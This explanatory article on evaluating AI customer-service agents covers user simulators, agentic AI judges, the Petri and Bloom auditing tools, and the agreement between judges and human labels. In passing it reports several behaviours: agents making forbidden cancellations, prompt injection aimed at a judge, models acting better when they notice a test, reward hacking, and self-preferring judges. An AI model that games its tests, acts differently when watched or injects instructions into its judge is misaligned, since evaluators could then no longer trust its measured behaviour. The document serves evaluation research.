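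| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How early and how densely the customer gives details | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
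| Outcome calibration | 100 minus the calibration error | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Evaluation | Answers to a survey about the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Index (the average)** | | **92.7** | **76.0** |

The scores for people come from comparing the batches with each other. DeepSeek V3.1 was the best simulator. For the four kinds of behaviour, a program counts features such as polite words and scores each one by

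$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

where M is the simulator's figure and H is people's. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, against 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The word counts are crude. In particular, the "error reaction" part covers the whole conversation, so it includes frustration that has nothing to do with an error by the agent.

The calibration error is more trustworthy here than in *Lost in Simulation*. Zhou, Sun and colleagues set each task's difficulty by averaging over all the simulators, so the difficulty estimate depends much less on a few lucky runs. They also measured an error of 8.1 points between batches of people, so DeepSeek's 11.9 is not far from what another group of people would produce.

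A high index doesn't guarantee a realistic success rate, because outcome calibration makes up only one sixth of the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as people, but its index of 60.3 was the fourth-lowest. GPT-5.1 had the fourth-highest index despite an error of 17.2 points. For a company estimating its agent's success rate, the calibration error is a better guide than the index.

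The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to an "easy mode" in which simulated customers give complete information and cooperate when things go wrong. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and needed three.

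This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Agents succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, which the researchers attributed to the models' weak instruction-following rather than greater realism. They also prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and gave fewer details at the start, as people do. But it hedged more than twice as often as people, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

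### What people thought of the conversations

After each conversation, participants completed a survey about whether the agent had succeeded and how pleasant it was to deal with. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. It rated the agent 1.11 points higher than participants did for human-likeness on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. Its ratings of task success were slightly lower than theirs. Some of the difference may come from the interface, which showed participants the agent's intermediate steps. Some participants said this made its replies seem wordy.

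The benchmark's reward was almost unrelated to participants' judgments. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures and in at most 67% of those it marked as successes. They also rated efficiency, smoothness and overall quality nearly the same in both sets of conversations.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the reward can't replace people's judgments of quality, and the data support them. Customers' approval can't replace the reward either, because a customer doesn't see the database or know the full policy, and may be happy with a cancellation that the airline forbids. A company needs to measure both, since an agent can follow every rule and still drive customers away. Some of the disagreement between the reward and people's judgments could come from errors in the original answer keys, which the study did not correct.

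### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers are much more polite than people and that agents do somewhat better with them on average. Seshadri and colleagues found a gap of about 5 points, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues found gaps ranging from below zero to 14 points, depending on the simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, people and GPT-4o wrote messages of about the same length, whereas Zhou, Sun and colleagues found the simulators too wordy. The studies used different agents, tasks and instructions, so each result could be right in its own setting.

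The larger gap in the evidence is that each study had people talk to only one agent. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, a 2023 book on simulated users, argues that a simulator for testing should above all help identify the better of two systems. A company can still use simulation to choose between agents if it adds 10 points to every agent's score, but may choose the wrong one if it hides one agent's trouble with vague customers. Neither study can show which of these happens. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test of five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got a similar ranking of simulators, but they didn't recruit people to talk to it.

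Agreement among several simulators is weak evidence that they behave like real users, because they may all be wrong in the same way. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators and found that many behaved alike. A simple classifier could distinguish each of them from real users with 91 to 99.6% accuracy.

### Attempts to build more faithful simulators

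For *RealUserSim*, Zhu and colleagues extracted 7,275 profiles from real conversations with chatbots. Each profile contains commands such as "use filler words", with examples from the person's own messages. An AI judge compared simulated conversations with the originals on five aspects of behaviour. It found a match in 45.3% of cases when the simulated users had profiles, and in 24.2% when they didn't. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without profiles, while the average for the other four aspects rose from 7% to 33%.

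Adding these profiles to τ-bench lowered the agent's success by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The change ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5 depending on the simulator, so neither average is clearly different from zero. Some of the new failures happened because the simulator stopped following the scenario. One task requires the customer to ask for a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A simulator with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel at the first attempt, which the benchmark counts as the agent's failure.

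Zhu and colleagues had no human conversations on τ-bench to compare with. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, published in October, made that comparison with 483 of the conversations from the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Their own method, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the person's behaviour and style, and then into written commands for any simulator model. They also tested PPol, which generates personas designed to look realistic. The table shows how far each method's success rate was from the 61% that the agent achieved with people, in percentage points:

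| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

A plain simulator with no persona did at least as well as PPol and RealUserSim with every model. PPol scored highest for natural behaviour with GPT and Gemini but had the least accurate success rates. CUE clearly improved on the plain simulator only with Gemini. For these results, CUE had seen the conversation it was imitating, but it did about as well with GPT and Gemini when it used newly generated personas. A simulator can evidently sound like a customer without producing the right success rate, so a developer has to test for both.

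*VISTA* aims to make simulators both more capable and more natural. Its simulated customers can look things up on web pages, as a shopper would, and through direct requests to software. With GPT-5.4 as the simulator, an AI judge found 79 distinct failures in a shopping agent when the customers used both methods, 69 when they used only web pages, and 64 when they used only direct requests. *VISTA*'s main realism scores measure whether the customer's messages fit its instructions, and nearly all were above 92%, but human annotators gave the simulators only about 2 out of 3 for human-likeness.

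### Participants are not customers either

The people in both τ-bench studies were paid to act out a script. They had no real order to return and lost no money if the agent made a mistake. A real customer knows what they bought and what they want, but a participant has to find this in a paragraph of instructions. If they overlook part of it, the state check fails the agent for leaving out a step it was never asked to take.

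This seems to have happened often. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They held the customer responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation, and the agent alone responsible for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. Some of the customers' errors, such as ambiguous requests, would also occur in real service. Others come from the role-play, so a lower success rate with people isn't necessarily a better estimate of success with real customers.

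Zhou, Sun and colleagues used an AI judge to discard conversations with poor role-playing or careless survey answers. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge accepted 2 of the 11 that a researcher had rejected and rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher had accepted. Such a filter removes careless participants but may also remove some of the odd behaviour that makes people hard to simulate.

Researchers can avoid scripting users by working from records of real sessions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) used 351 sessions in which people worked with agents on their own projects, such as web apps, games and automated workflows. A simulator received a profile of each person and repeated the session with another agent. The researchers then introduced ten faults, such as giving the simulator the wrong goal or telling it to approve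 broken work, and checked whether existing measures of simulator quality gave lower scores.

*VISTA*'s measures detected five of the ten faults, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. When the fault was that every simulated user approved broken work, even *VISTA*'s best measure for it nearly always scored the faulty group higher than the sound one. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers chose both the faults and the measures. The result also depends on how common a fault is, since their population measures missed groups in which up to half of the simulated users approved broken work.

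None of the six simulators compared was best at everything. The simulator whose ranking of agents best matched the ranking from real users was not the one that reproduced users' behaviour most faithfully. The reference ranking came from an AI judge's labels of how real users reacted, so it isn't a direct record of success. Building a web app is also a very different task from cancelling a flight.

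For one of the planted faults, they told the simulator to excuse one agent's errors and give that agent warmer feedback. This fault changed the agents' scores and ranking, so it matters especially to a company choosing between agents. None of the four existing sets of measures detected the fault.

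## How AI evaluators reach a verdict

After a test conversation ends, the tester has to decide whether the agent succeeded. AI evaluators do this in different ways, which a single trial from the airline example can show. In that trial, the agent should refuse a request on 15 May to cancel an uninsured economy ticket booked on 5 May. If it instead looks up the reservation, cancels it and sends a friendly confirmation, the correct verdict is a fail.

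### Judging from a fixed package

The simplest AI judge receives everything it will ever see in a single prompt, usually the transcript and a rubric. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this design as

$$\hat{y}=J(x,C),$$

where x is the thing to be judged (here the transcript), C is the context supplied with it, such as the rubric, and ŷ is the verdict.

In Anthropic's example rubric for a refund conversation, the agent should show empathy, explain the resolution clearly, and base its reply on the policy it looked up. An agent that wrongly cancels a ticket can easily meet the first two criteria. Whether the judge notices that the agent broke the policy depends largely on whether C includes the policy document, which the judge in Im's example never received. The easiest way to improve a judge may therefore be to give it better input.

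That only works if the developer knows in advance what the judge will need and can supply it. Sometimes the transcript doesn't record what happened, as with the ambiguous error message discussed earlier. You et al. add that a verdict may depend on facts the judge's model never learned, such as a change to a medical guideline after the model was trained.

Researchers first studied this kind of judge on single chatbot answers, often by showing it two answers to the same question and asking which was better. By 2023 they had reported that judges tended to favour answers in a particular position (often the first), longer answers, and answers written by the judge's own model. A tester can expose position bias by swapping the order of the answers and asking again. This bias doesn't arise when a judge grades one trial as a pass or a fail, but it could if a company asked a judge to compare two agents'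 transcripts. The other two biases could still affect single trials, for example when an agent writes a long, reassuring closing message or runs on the same model as its judge.

### A judge that gathers evidence

An agentic judge can look things up before it decides. You and colleagues define it as a loop:

$$\begin{aligned}a_t&\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)&&\text{(next check)}\\ o_t&=\Omega(a_t)&&\text{(evidence)}\\ s_{t+1}&=u(s_t,a_t,o_t)&&\text{(updated notes)}\\ \hat{y}&=g(s_T)&&\text{(verdict)}\end{aligned}$$

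The judge keeps notes, written s_t at step t, which at first contain the transcript and any rubric. At each step, the judge uses the rule π to choose a check, the function Ω returns the result, and the update u adds that result to the notes. After the last step, T, the function g turns the notes into a verdict.

On the cancellation, the loop might run like this:

| Step | Check | Evidence returned | Added to the notes |
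|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the cancellation policy | Any one of four conditions is enough | Check booking date, cabin, insurance and flight status |
| 2 | Look up the reservation | Economy, booked 5 May, no insurance, now cancelled | The cancellation took effect; three conditions fail |
| 3 | Look up the flight | Running as planned | The last condition fails |
| Stop | | | Verdict: fail |

The judge can stop after step 3 because no further fact about the booking could make the cancellation legitimate. If step 2 had shown a business-class ticket, the judge could have stopped there, at least on the question of whether the policy allowed the cancellation.

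You et al. also include judges whose loop always runs the same checks in the same order. To meet their requirement, a judge must run at least one check that obtains evidence, tests a specific claim or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check's findings, and it must use the result in its verdict. A judge that plans checks but never carries them out doesn't qualify.

### Tools, planning, memory and cooperating judges

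You and colleagues sort the methods for building such judges into four groups, which a developer can combine.

Judges use tools to gather evidence. Of the 34 judges whose tools the survey classified, 17 could run code, 13 could search the web and 8 could search a fixed collection of documents or data. Only 2 could operate software through its graphical interface. Some judges follow a fixed rule for calling tools, such as always running code for mathematical answers. Others call a tool only when the evidence seems insufficient, or choose each check based on the previous result.

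Planning covers what to check (in the example, the four conditions) and how to check it (the order of the lookups). A bad plan can make an otherwise careful judgment wrong. If the plan omits the insurance check, the judge will fail an agent that correctly cancelled an insured customer's ticket.

Memory lets the judge reuse what it has found. Most judges keep only short notes for the current case, but a few store past failures to guide later cases, which can also preserve mistakes. A judge that noted "economy tickets can't be cancelled" after this trial would then mark agents as failing when they had handled insured customers properly.

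Several judges can divide the work. One might check the reservation and another the flight, while a third combines their findings. Judges can also look for errors in each other's verdicts. If one passes the trial because the customer sounded satisfied, another could flag the missing insurance and trigger a new assessment.

Adding votes doesn't by itself make a judge agentic under this definition, even if the voters have different personalities. Three copies of a judge that all lack the policy document may well all vote for a pass without checking anything new.

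The judge's added capabilities create new risks. It may look up the wrong record or misread the right one, and its verdict will still seem well supported. You et al. also warn of prompt injection, in which text that the judge reads contains instructions aimed at it. An agent under test could, in principle, leave such text in a file. A judge with permission to change records might alter the database it is supposed to inspect, so read-only access is safer.

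### The original study on software projects

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Agent-as-a-Judge* and tested it on programming. They wrote 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images at a certain resolution in a certain folder. Three open-source coding agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempted every task. Three experts then judged whether each agent had met each requirement. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the requirements, so the three debated until they agreed.

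The agentic judge maps the project's files, finds those relevant to a requirement, reads them and decides whether the project meets it. The table shows how often each kind of judge agreed with the experts' consensus. The AI judges in the table saw the finished projects but not the agents' transcripts. The last row gives the agreement rate for a hypothetical judge that fails every requirement, calculated from the share of requirements met.

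| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed package | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agentic judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Single expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Fails every requirement | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

The agentic judge did about as well as a single expert. On OpenHands, the fixed-package judge was hardly better than a judge that marked every requirement as failed. It reached 84.2% agreement on MetaGPT mostly because that agent rarely met a requirement. Adding carefully collected transcripts raised its agreement to about 71% on OpenHands but lowered it to 69% on MetaGPT, below the last row of the table.

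Zhuge and colleagues added the judge's parts one at a time and found that the benefit came from looking at the right files. On OpenHands, a judge that only answered questions about the requirements reached 65.0%. Adding a map of the project raised this to 76.0%, reading files raised it to 82.2%, and locating the relevant files raised it to 90.4%. Retrieving passages from the transcript made no further difference for this agent. They left planning and memory modules out of the final version because the planning was unstable and the memory caused one wrong judgment to lead to others.

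Agreement on individual requirements doesn't guarantee agreement on whole tasks. The agentic judge marked three of GPT-Pilot's 55 tasks as fully solved, while the experts marked only one.

The AI judges were much faster and cheaper than the human experts. The experts spent 86.5 hours, which the researchers priced at $1,297.50 by assuming a wage of $15 an hour. Hiring experts would probably cost much more. The agentic judge, which gathered its own evidence, took about two hours and cost $30.58. The fixed-package judge took only 11 minutes but cost nearly as much, $29.63, because it didn't select which material to read.

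### The same model with and without tools

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader and more recent test, using 516 trials of 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. For all tasks except web research, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state and let the judge inspect it.

The researchers also tried to remove shortcuts. Successful trials with office software usually have fewer steps than failed ones, so a judge could score well by counting steps. They therefore chose some long successes and short failures. They also put the file and database transcripts into a single format so that a model's writing style wouldn't influence the judge.

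Their measure, F1, combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that were right) with recall (the share of successful trials that it passed):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Two models judged the trials both with and without tools, with these F1 scores in per cent:

| Task | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek V3.2, tools |
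|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (broad) | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Web research (deep) | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| **Average** | **59.0** | **72.4** | **64.5** | **77.3** |

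Tools helped both models on every kind of task, by about 13 points on average. This is good evidence that gathering evidence improves verdicts, since the model was the same in each comparison. (The labels for the broad web research are less trustworthy than the rest, because six AI models supplied them by majority vote.)

The result is less encouraging for an airline, because both models gained least on databases, the closest match to a booking system. This may be because a transcript of database work already contains the queries and their results, which leaves less to discover.

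The absolute scores are also less impressive than they look. If half the trials in a set succeeded, a judge that passes every trial has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. Shi and colleagues kept up to three successes and three failures for each database task, so their set should be roughly balanced. GPT-5 mini's 67.3% with tools is therefore about what it would have scored by passing every trial.

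A better model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1% without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools but lower than DeepSeek with tools. The main experiment gave tools only to the two cheaper models, for budget reasons, so it doesn't show how much Gemini would have gained from them. Letting DeepSeek take more steps improved its verdicts, particularly when the original limit was low. Increasing reasoning effort helped less reliably. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 72.4% at low effort to 76.0% at medium, then fell to 73.8% at high.

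### Rubrics in the form of a tree

A developer can make judging easier by splitting one large question into many small ones. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 130 web-research tasks, such as finding several pieces of furniture that meet a list of requirements and fit a budget. Each task has its own judge, a script that calls OpenAI's o4-mini in two roles. The extractor pulls names, prices and links from the agent's answer, and the verifier checks individual claims, often against the web page the agent cited.

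The rubric is a tree. Each leaf is a yes-or-no check that scores 1 or 0, and every other node gets its score from the nodes below it, its children. Some children are critical, which means that the parent fails if they do. The score of node v is

$$s(v)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1,}\\ \text{the average of the non-critical children} & \text{if all critical children score 1,}\\ 1 & \text{if all children are critical and score 1.}\end{cases}$$

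For the airline trial, a critical leaf might be "the reservation is still active", with two non-critical leaves for explaining the refusal and for answering politely. An agent that refuses politely but gives no reason scores 0.5. The agent that cancelled the ticket scores 0, however well it explained itself. Checks can also run in sequence, so that if the agent opened the wrong reservation, the judge skips the later checks.

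The real trees have 50 nodes on average, and the largest has 603. A model drafted each script, and people then corrected it in two rounds. Building the whole benchmark, including the tasks, took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task. This design moves much of the human work from grading to preparation, which is worthwhile only if the company reuses the tasks many times.

To check the judges, one person who hadn't helped build them made the same yes-or-no decisions about two agents' answers to 15 randomly chosen tasks. The person and the judges disagreed on 35 of 720 decisions. A developer of the judges then reviewed the disagreements with that person and concluded that the person had been wrong in 27. Another arose because web sources contradicted each other. The remaining 7 were errors by the judges. The verifier decided wrongly in three, and information hidden in collapsed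 sections of web pages caused the other four. Gou and colleagues therefore report that the judges were right 99% of the time.

That figure is probably somewhat too high. The reviewer checked only the disagreements, so any mistake that the person and the judge both made still counts as correct. The reviewer had also helped develop the judges and was not an independent expert. Before the review, agreement was 95%, which is still very good.

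Accuracy may be lower for whole answers, because seven errors spread over 30 answers could affect up to 23% of them, and a single error on a critical leaf can make a whole branch of the tree fail. Even so, breaking the question into small factual checks seems to have worked well here. This method suits policies like the airline's, where each condition is a fact that someone can look up, better than criteria such as tact.

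### Uneven results on chatbot answers

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three judges that reason at length but gather no evidence. The benchmarks contain pairs of chatbot answers, and the judge has to pick the better answer in each pair, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Judge | Agentic | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
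| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| RRM | No | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |

TIR-Judge, which runs code to check answers, did best on two of the three benchmarks. The other four agentic judges all did worse than every non-agentic judge on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

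These results don't contradict *AJ-Bench*. Each judge uses a different model or training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of gathering evidence. Some scores come from the original papers and others from the survey's own runs. The benchmarks also consist of finished texts with no database or files to check, so for many pairs there may be little to look up. The results do show that a judge described as agentic isn't necessarily good, and that a judge's score on chatbot answers is a poor predictor of how well it would grade an agent.

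### Evaluators that run the whole test

The judges described so far all receive a finished trial, but two open-source tools from Anthropic, Petri and Bloom, also create it. Developers mainly use them to look for worrying behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests, but the method would also work for a customer-service policy.

Petri uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor plays the user and simulates the tools, following a short written instruction called a seed. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The target is the model under test, and the judge scores the transcript. Petri explores many kinds of behaviour at once, while Bloom measures how often one behaviour occurs.

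Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages. A company could start them by entering the behaviour "cancels bookings that the policy forbids cancelling":

1. **Understanding.** A model works out what the behaviour would look like and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** It invents scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, such as a customer with an uninsured economy ticket and a sick relative.
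3. **Rollout.** It plays both the customer and the booking system, making up the tools' replies as it goes. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. Bloom then reports the elicitation rate, usually the share of transcripts that score at least 7, and another model summarises the results.

Because the booking system is imaginary, there is no database for a state check. Bloom invents scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so the elicitation rate doesn't predict how often the agent would break the policy once deployed. It is better suited to comparing two versions of an agent under the same settings.

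Gupta and colleagues used this method to test 16 models for four behaviours, with 300 conversations for each combination, or 19,200 in total. They say designing and generating the tests took only a few days, but they don't give a price.

#### How the developers validated Bloom

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

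A high rank correlation doesn't show that the elicitation rate is right. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would rank them perfectly but push too many over the threshold of 7. The researchers therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus agreed with the researchers best in the low and high groups.

In a consistency test, judges scored 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably.

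Another experiment tested all four stages together. The researchers secretly instructed models to show ten odd habits, then checked whether Bloom scored them higher than the same models without the instructions. It did for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one in the transcripts. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in one respect, because the researchers knew which models had the hidden instructions and didn't need to rely on their own labels. But obvious habits are easier to detect than an occasional breach of a refund policy.

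The model that conducts the conversation also affects the result. For the habit of growing more and more enthusiastic, the instructed and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. A low score from Bloom can therefore mean either that the target behaves well or that the evaluator failed to provoke the behavior.

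Gupta and colleagues also used Bloom to test for self-preference, one of the old biases. They asked four Claude models to choose between options, one of which was tied to the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased, as Anthropic had found earlier by another method. More reasoning reduced the bias in Claude Sonnet 4, mostly because the model identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

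#### Petri's judges and the problem of realism

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors on 181 seeds, which gave 362 transcripts for each target. Three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every transcript. Using several companies' models should limit the effect of self-preference, but it can't reveal an error that all three share. The release doesn't report a comparison with human labels, so there is less evidence for Petri's judges than for Bloom's. Anthropic also cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because absolute scores depend on which seeds the test includes.

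A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. *Petri 2.0* added more realistic seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. After these changes, several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the temptations were less obvious and the models missed them. Part of an apparent improvement in behaviour can therefore come from a change in the test.

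In May 2026 Anthropic released Petri 3.0, which incorporates Bloom, and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software. The release notes run to at least version 3.0.9. Petri 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so that users can change each independently. An add-on called Dish runs the target with its real instructions and harness. This matters when testing an agent because a simulated harness may behave differently from the one customers will use.

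*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested whether giving Petri's auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code made its transcripts harder to tell from real use. In tests for reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, the share of transcripts that won this comparison with real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, so the less realistic tests may have been adequate for measuring this behaviour.

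## AI judges compared with human labels and recorded outcomes

Researchers test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with a state check or with labels from people who examined the same trials. Some judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Others do barely better than a judge that passes every trial, including several in the study closest to the airline example.

### Four evaluators on 2,160 customer-service trials

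Im ran two agents, one using GPT-4.1 and one using the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent attempted every task three times in each of four conditions (one ordinary and three with added safeguards), which gave 2,160 trials. Four evaluators scored every trial:

- the benchmark's state check;
- an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, that read the transcript;
- the same judge with the policy document in its prompt;
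- the simple rule described earlier, which compares whether the task calls for a write with whether the agent made one.

The judge was consistent but agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of trials. It passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the state check failed, but failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the state check passed. A judge that passed every trial would have agreed with the state check 53.4% of the time, so reading the transcripts improved agreement by less than three percentage points.

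The state check can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the trials without seeing the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. They answered the same three questions about the task, the policy and the decision to change the database, then met to settle their disagreements. Im chose the 120 trials to cover different patterns of disagreement between the evaluators, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160.

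Im also gave the labelled trials to two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares each evaluator's verdicts with human labels on whether the agent handled the task correctly. The AI judges in the table read full transcripts. The two middle columns are calculated from the study's published figures.

| Evaluator | Agreed with people | Share of failed trials it passed | Share of successful trials it failed | Forbidden writes it passed |
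|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 89% | 2% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 62% | 89% | 0% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 77% | 9% | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 62% | 79% | 8% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 30% | 23% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0% | 74% | 0 of 11 |
| Write rule | 77% | 50% | 3% | 0 of 11 |
| State check | 82% | 16% | 20% | 0 of 11 |
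| A judge that passes everything | 57% | 100% | 0% | 11 of 11 |

The 11 forbidden writes are trials like the airline example, in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In the main experiment, which used shortened transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini marked all 11 as passes whether or not it was given the policy. Restoring the text cut from the transcripts made almost no difference.

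Giving the judges the policy hardly changed the two weaker ones and made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict. With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 trials that people considered right on all three questions, compared with 11 of the 55 without the policy.

The write rule also caught all 11, without calling a model, and none of the AI judges agreed with people significantly more often than it did. But the rule uses the benchmark's answer key to determine whether each task calls for a write, and a company would find that hard to reproduce. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. For a cancellation, however, the answer depends on the booking, so the company would first need code that checks the airline's four conditions. It could then use that code to block the forbidden call directly.

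The rule also missed many errors. People marked the agent's decision to write or not to write as wrong in 53 of the 120 trials, and the rule caught 24 of these and missed 29. In 25 of the 29, a write was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The state check caught 40 of the 53.

On policy compliance, no evaluator did better than a rule that calls every trial compliant, which would agree with people 69% of the time. The human labels were not very reliable either. Agreement between the two annotators rose from 65% to 74% after they aligned their criteria, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at about 0.3 because both had become more likely to answer "compliant".

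The study's results are limited in how far they apply. The agents and the main judge are models from April 2025, and all the judges come from OpenAI. Both annotators, one of whom was Im, worked for the same company. There were only 11 forbidden writes, so Sol's rate of passing them could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The strong lean towards passing is better supported for GPT-4.1-mini, because it also appears in the comparison with the state check on all 2,160 trials.

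### An AI checker that made the opposite mistake

The safeguards in Im's experiment also used GPT-4.1-mini, but to check each write before the agent could make it. In the strictest condition, the checker could send a write back for correction twice and then block it. Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline trials and 0.8% of retail trials. The safeguards didn't reduce these rates significantly.

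In retail, the safeguards may have made things worse. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 17 trials that the write rule had passed without safeguards failed in the strictest condition, while 4 changed from fail to pass. This could be chance, since the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the eight comparisons.

The transcripts suggest that missing information was a cause of the checker's wrong rejections. The checker received a digest of the conversation with each message cut to 800 characters. In one trial, it rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950 of the tool result, past the cutoff. In another, the digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The same model had passed nearly everything when used as a judge, so an AI evaluator's leniency doesn't depend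 only on its model.

### Why the correction formula can't rescue the weak judge

Im's false-pass figure of 39.9% for the original judge is a share of all trials, not just the failed ones, because the agreement rate (0.584), the false passes (0.399) and the false fails (0.018) add up to 1, apart from rounding. The same holds for the other evaluators.

People passed 56.8% of trials. The judge wrongly failed 1.8% of all trials and wrongly passed 39.9%, so it passed about 95% overall. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.550 / 0.568 = 0.97, and its specificity is 0.033 / 0.432 = 0.08. Youden's J, the denominator of the correction formula, is about 0.045.

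Dividing by 0.045 multiplies sampling error by about 22. If the judge's pass rate fell by one percentage point by chance, the corrected pass rate would fall by 22 points. Even if the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, the corrected pass rate from 2,160 independent verdicts would have a standard error of about 11 points. Labelling 120 randomly chosen trials by hand would give a standard error of 4.5 points. In practice, the judge's error rates are also uncertain, because the labelled sample contains only 52 failed trials.

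Sol without the policy has a J of about 0.46, so correction would multiply its sampling error by 2.2. That is tolerable for estimating a pass rate, but the judge misses too many forbidden writes to be the only safeguard.

### Failures that read like successes

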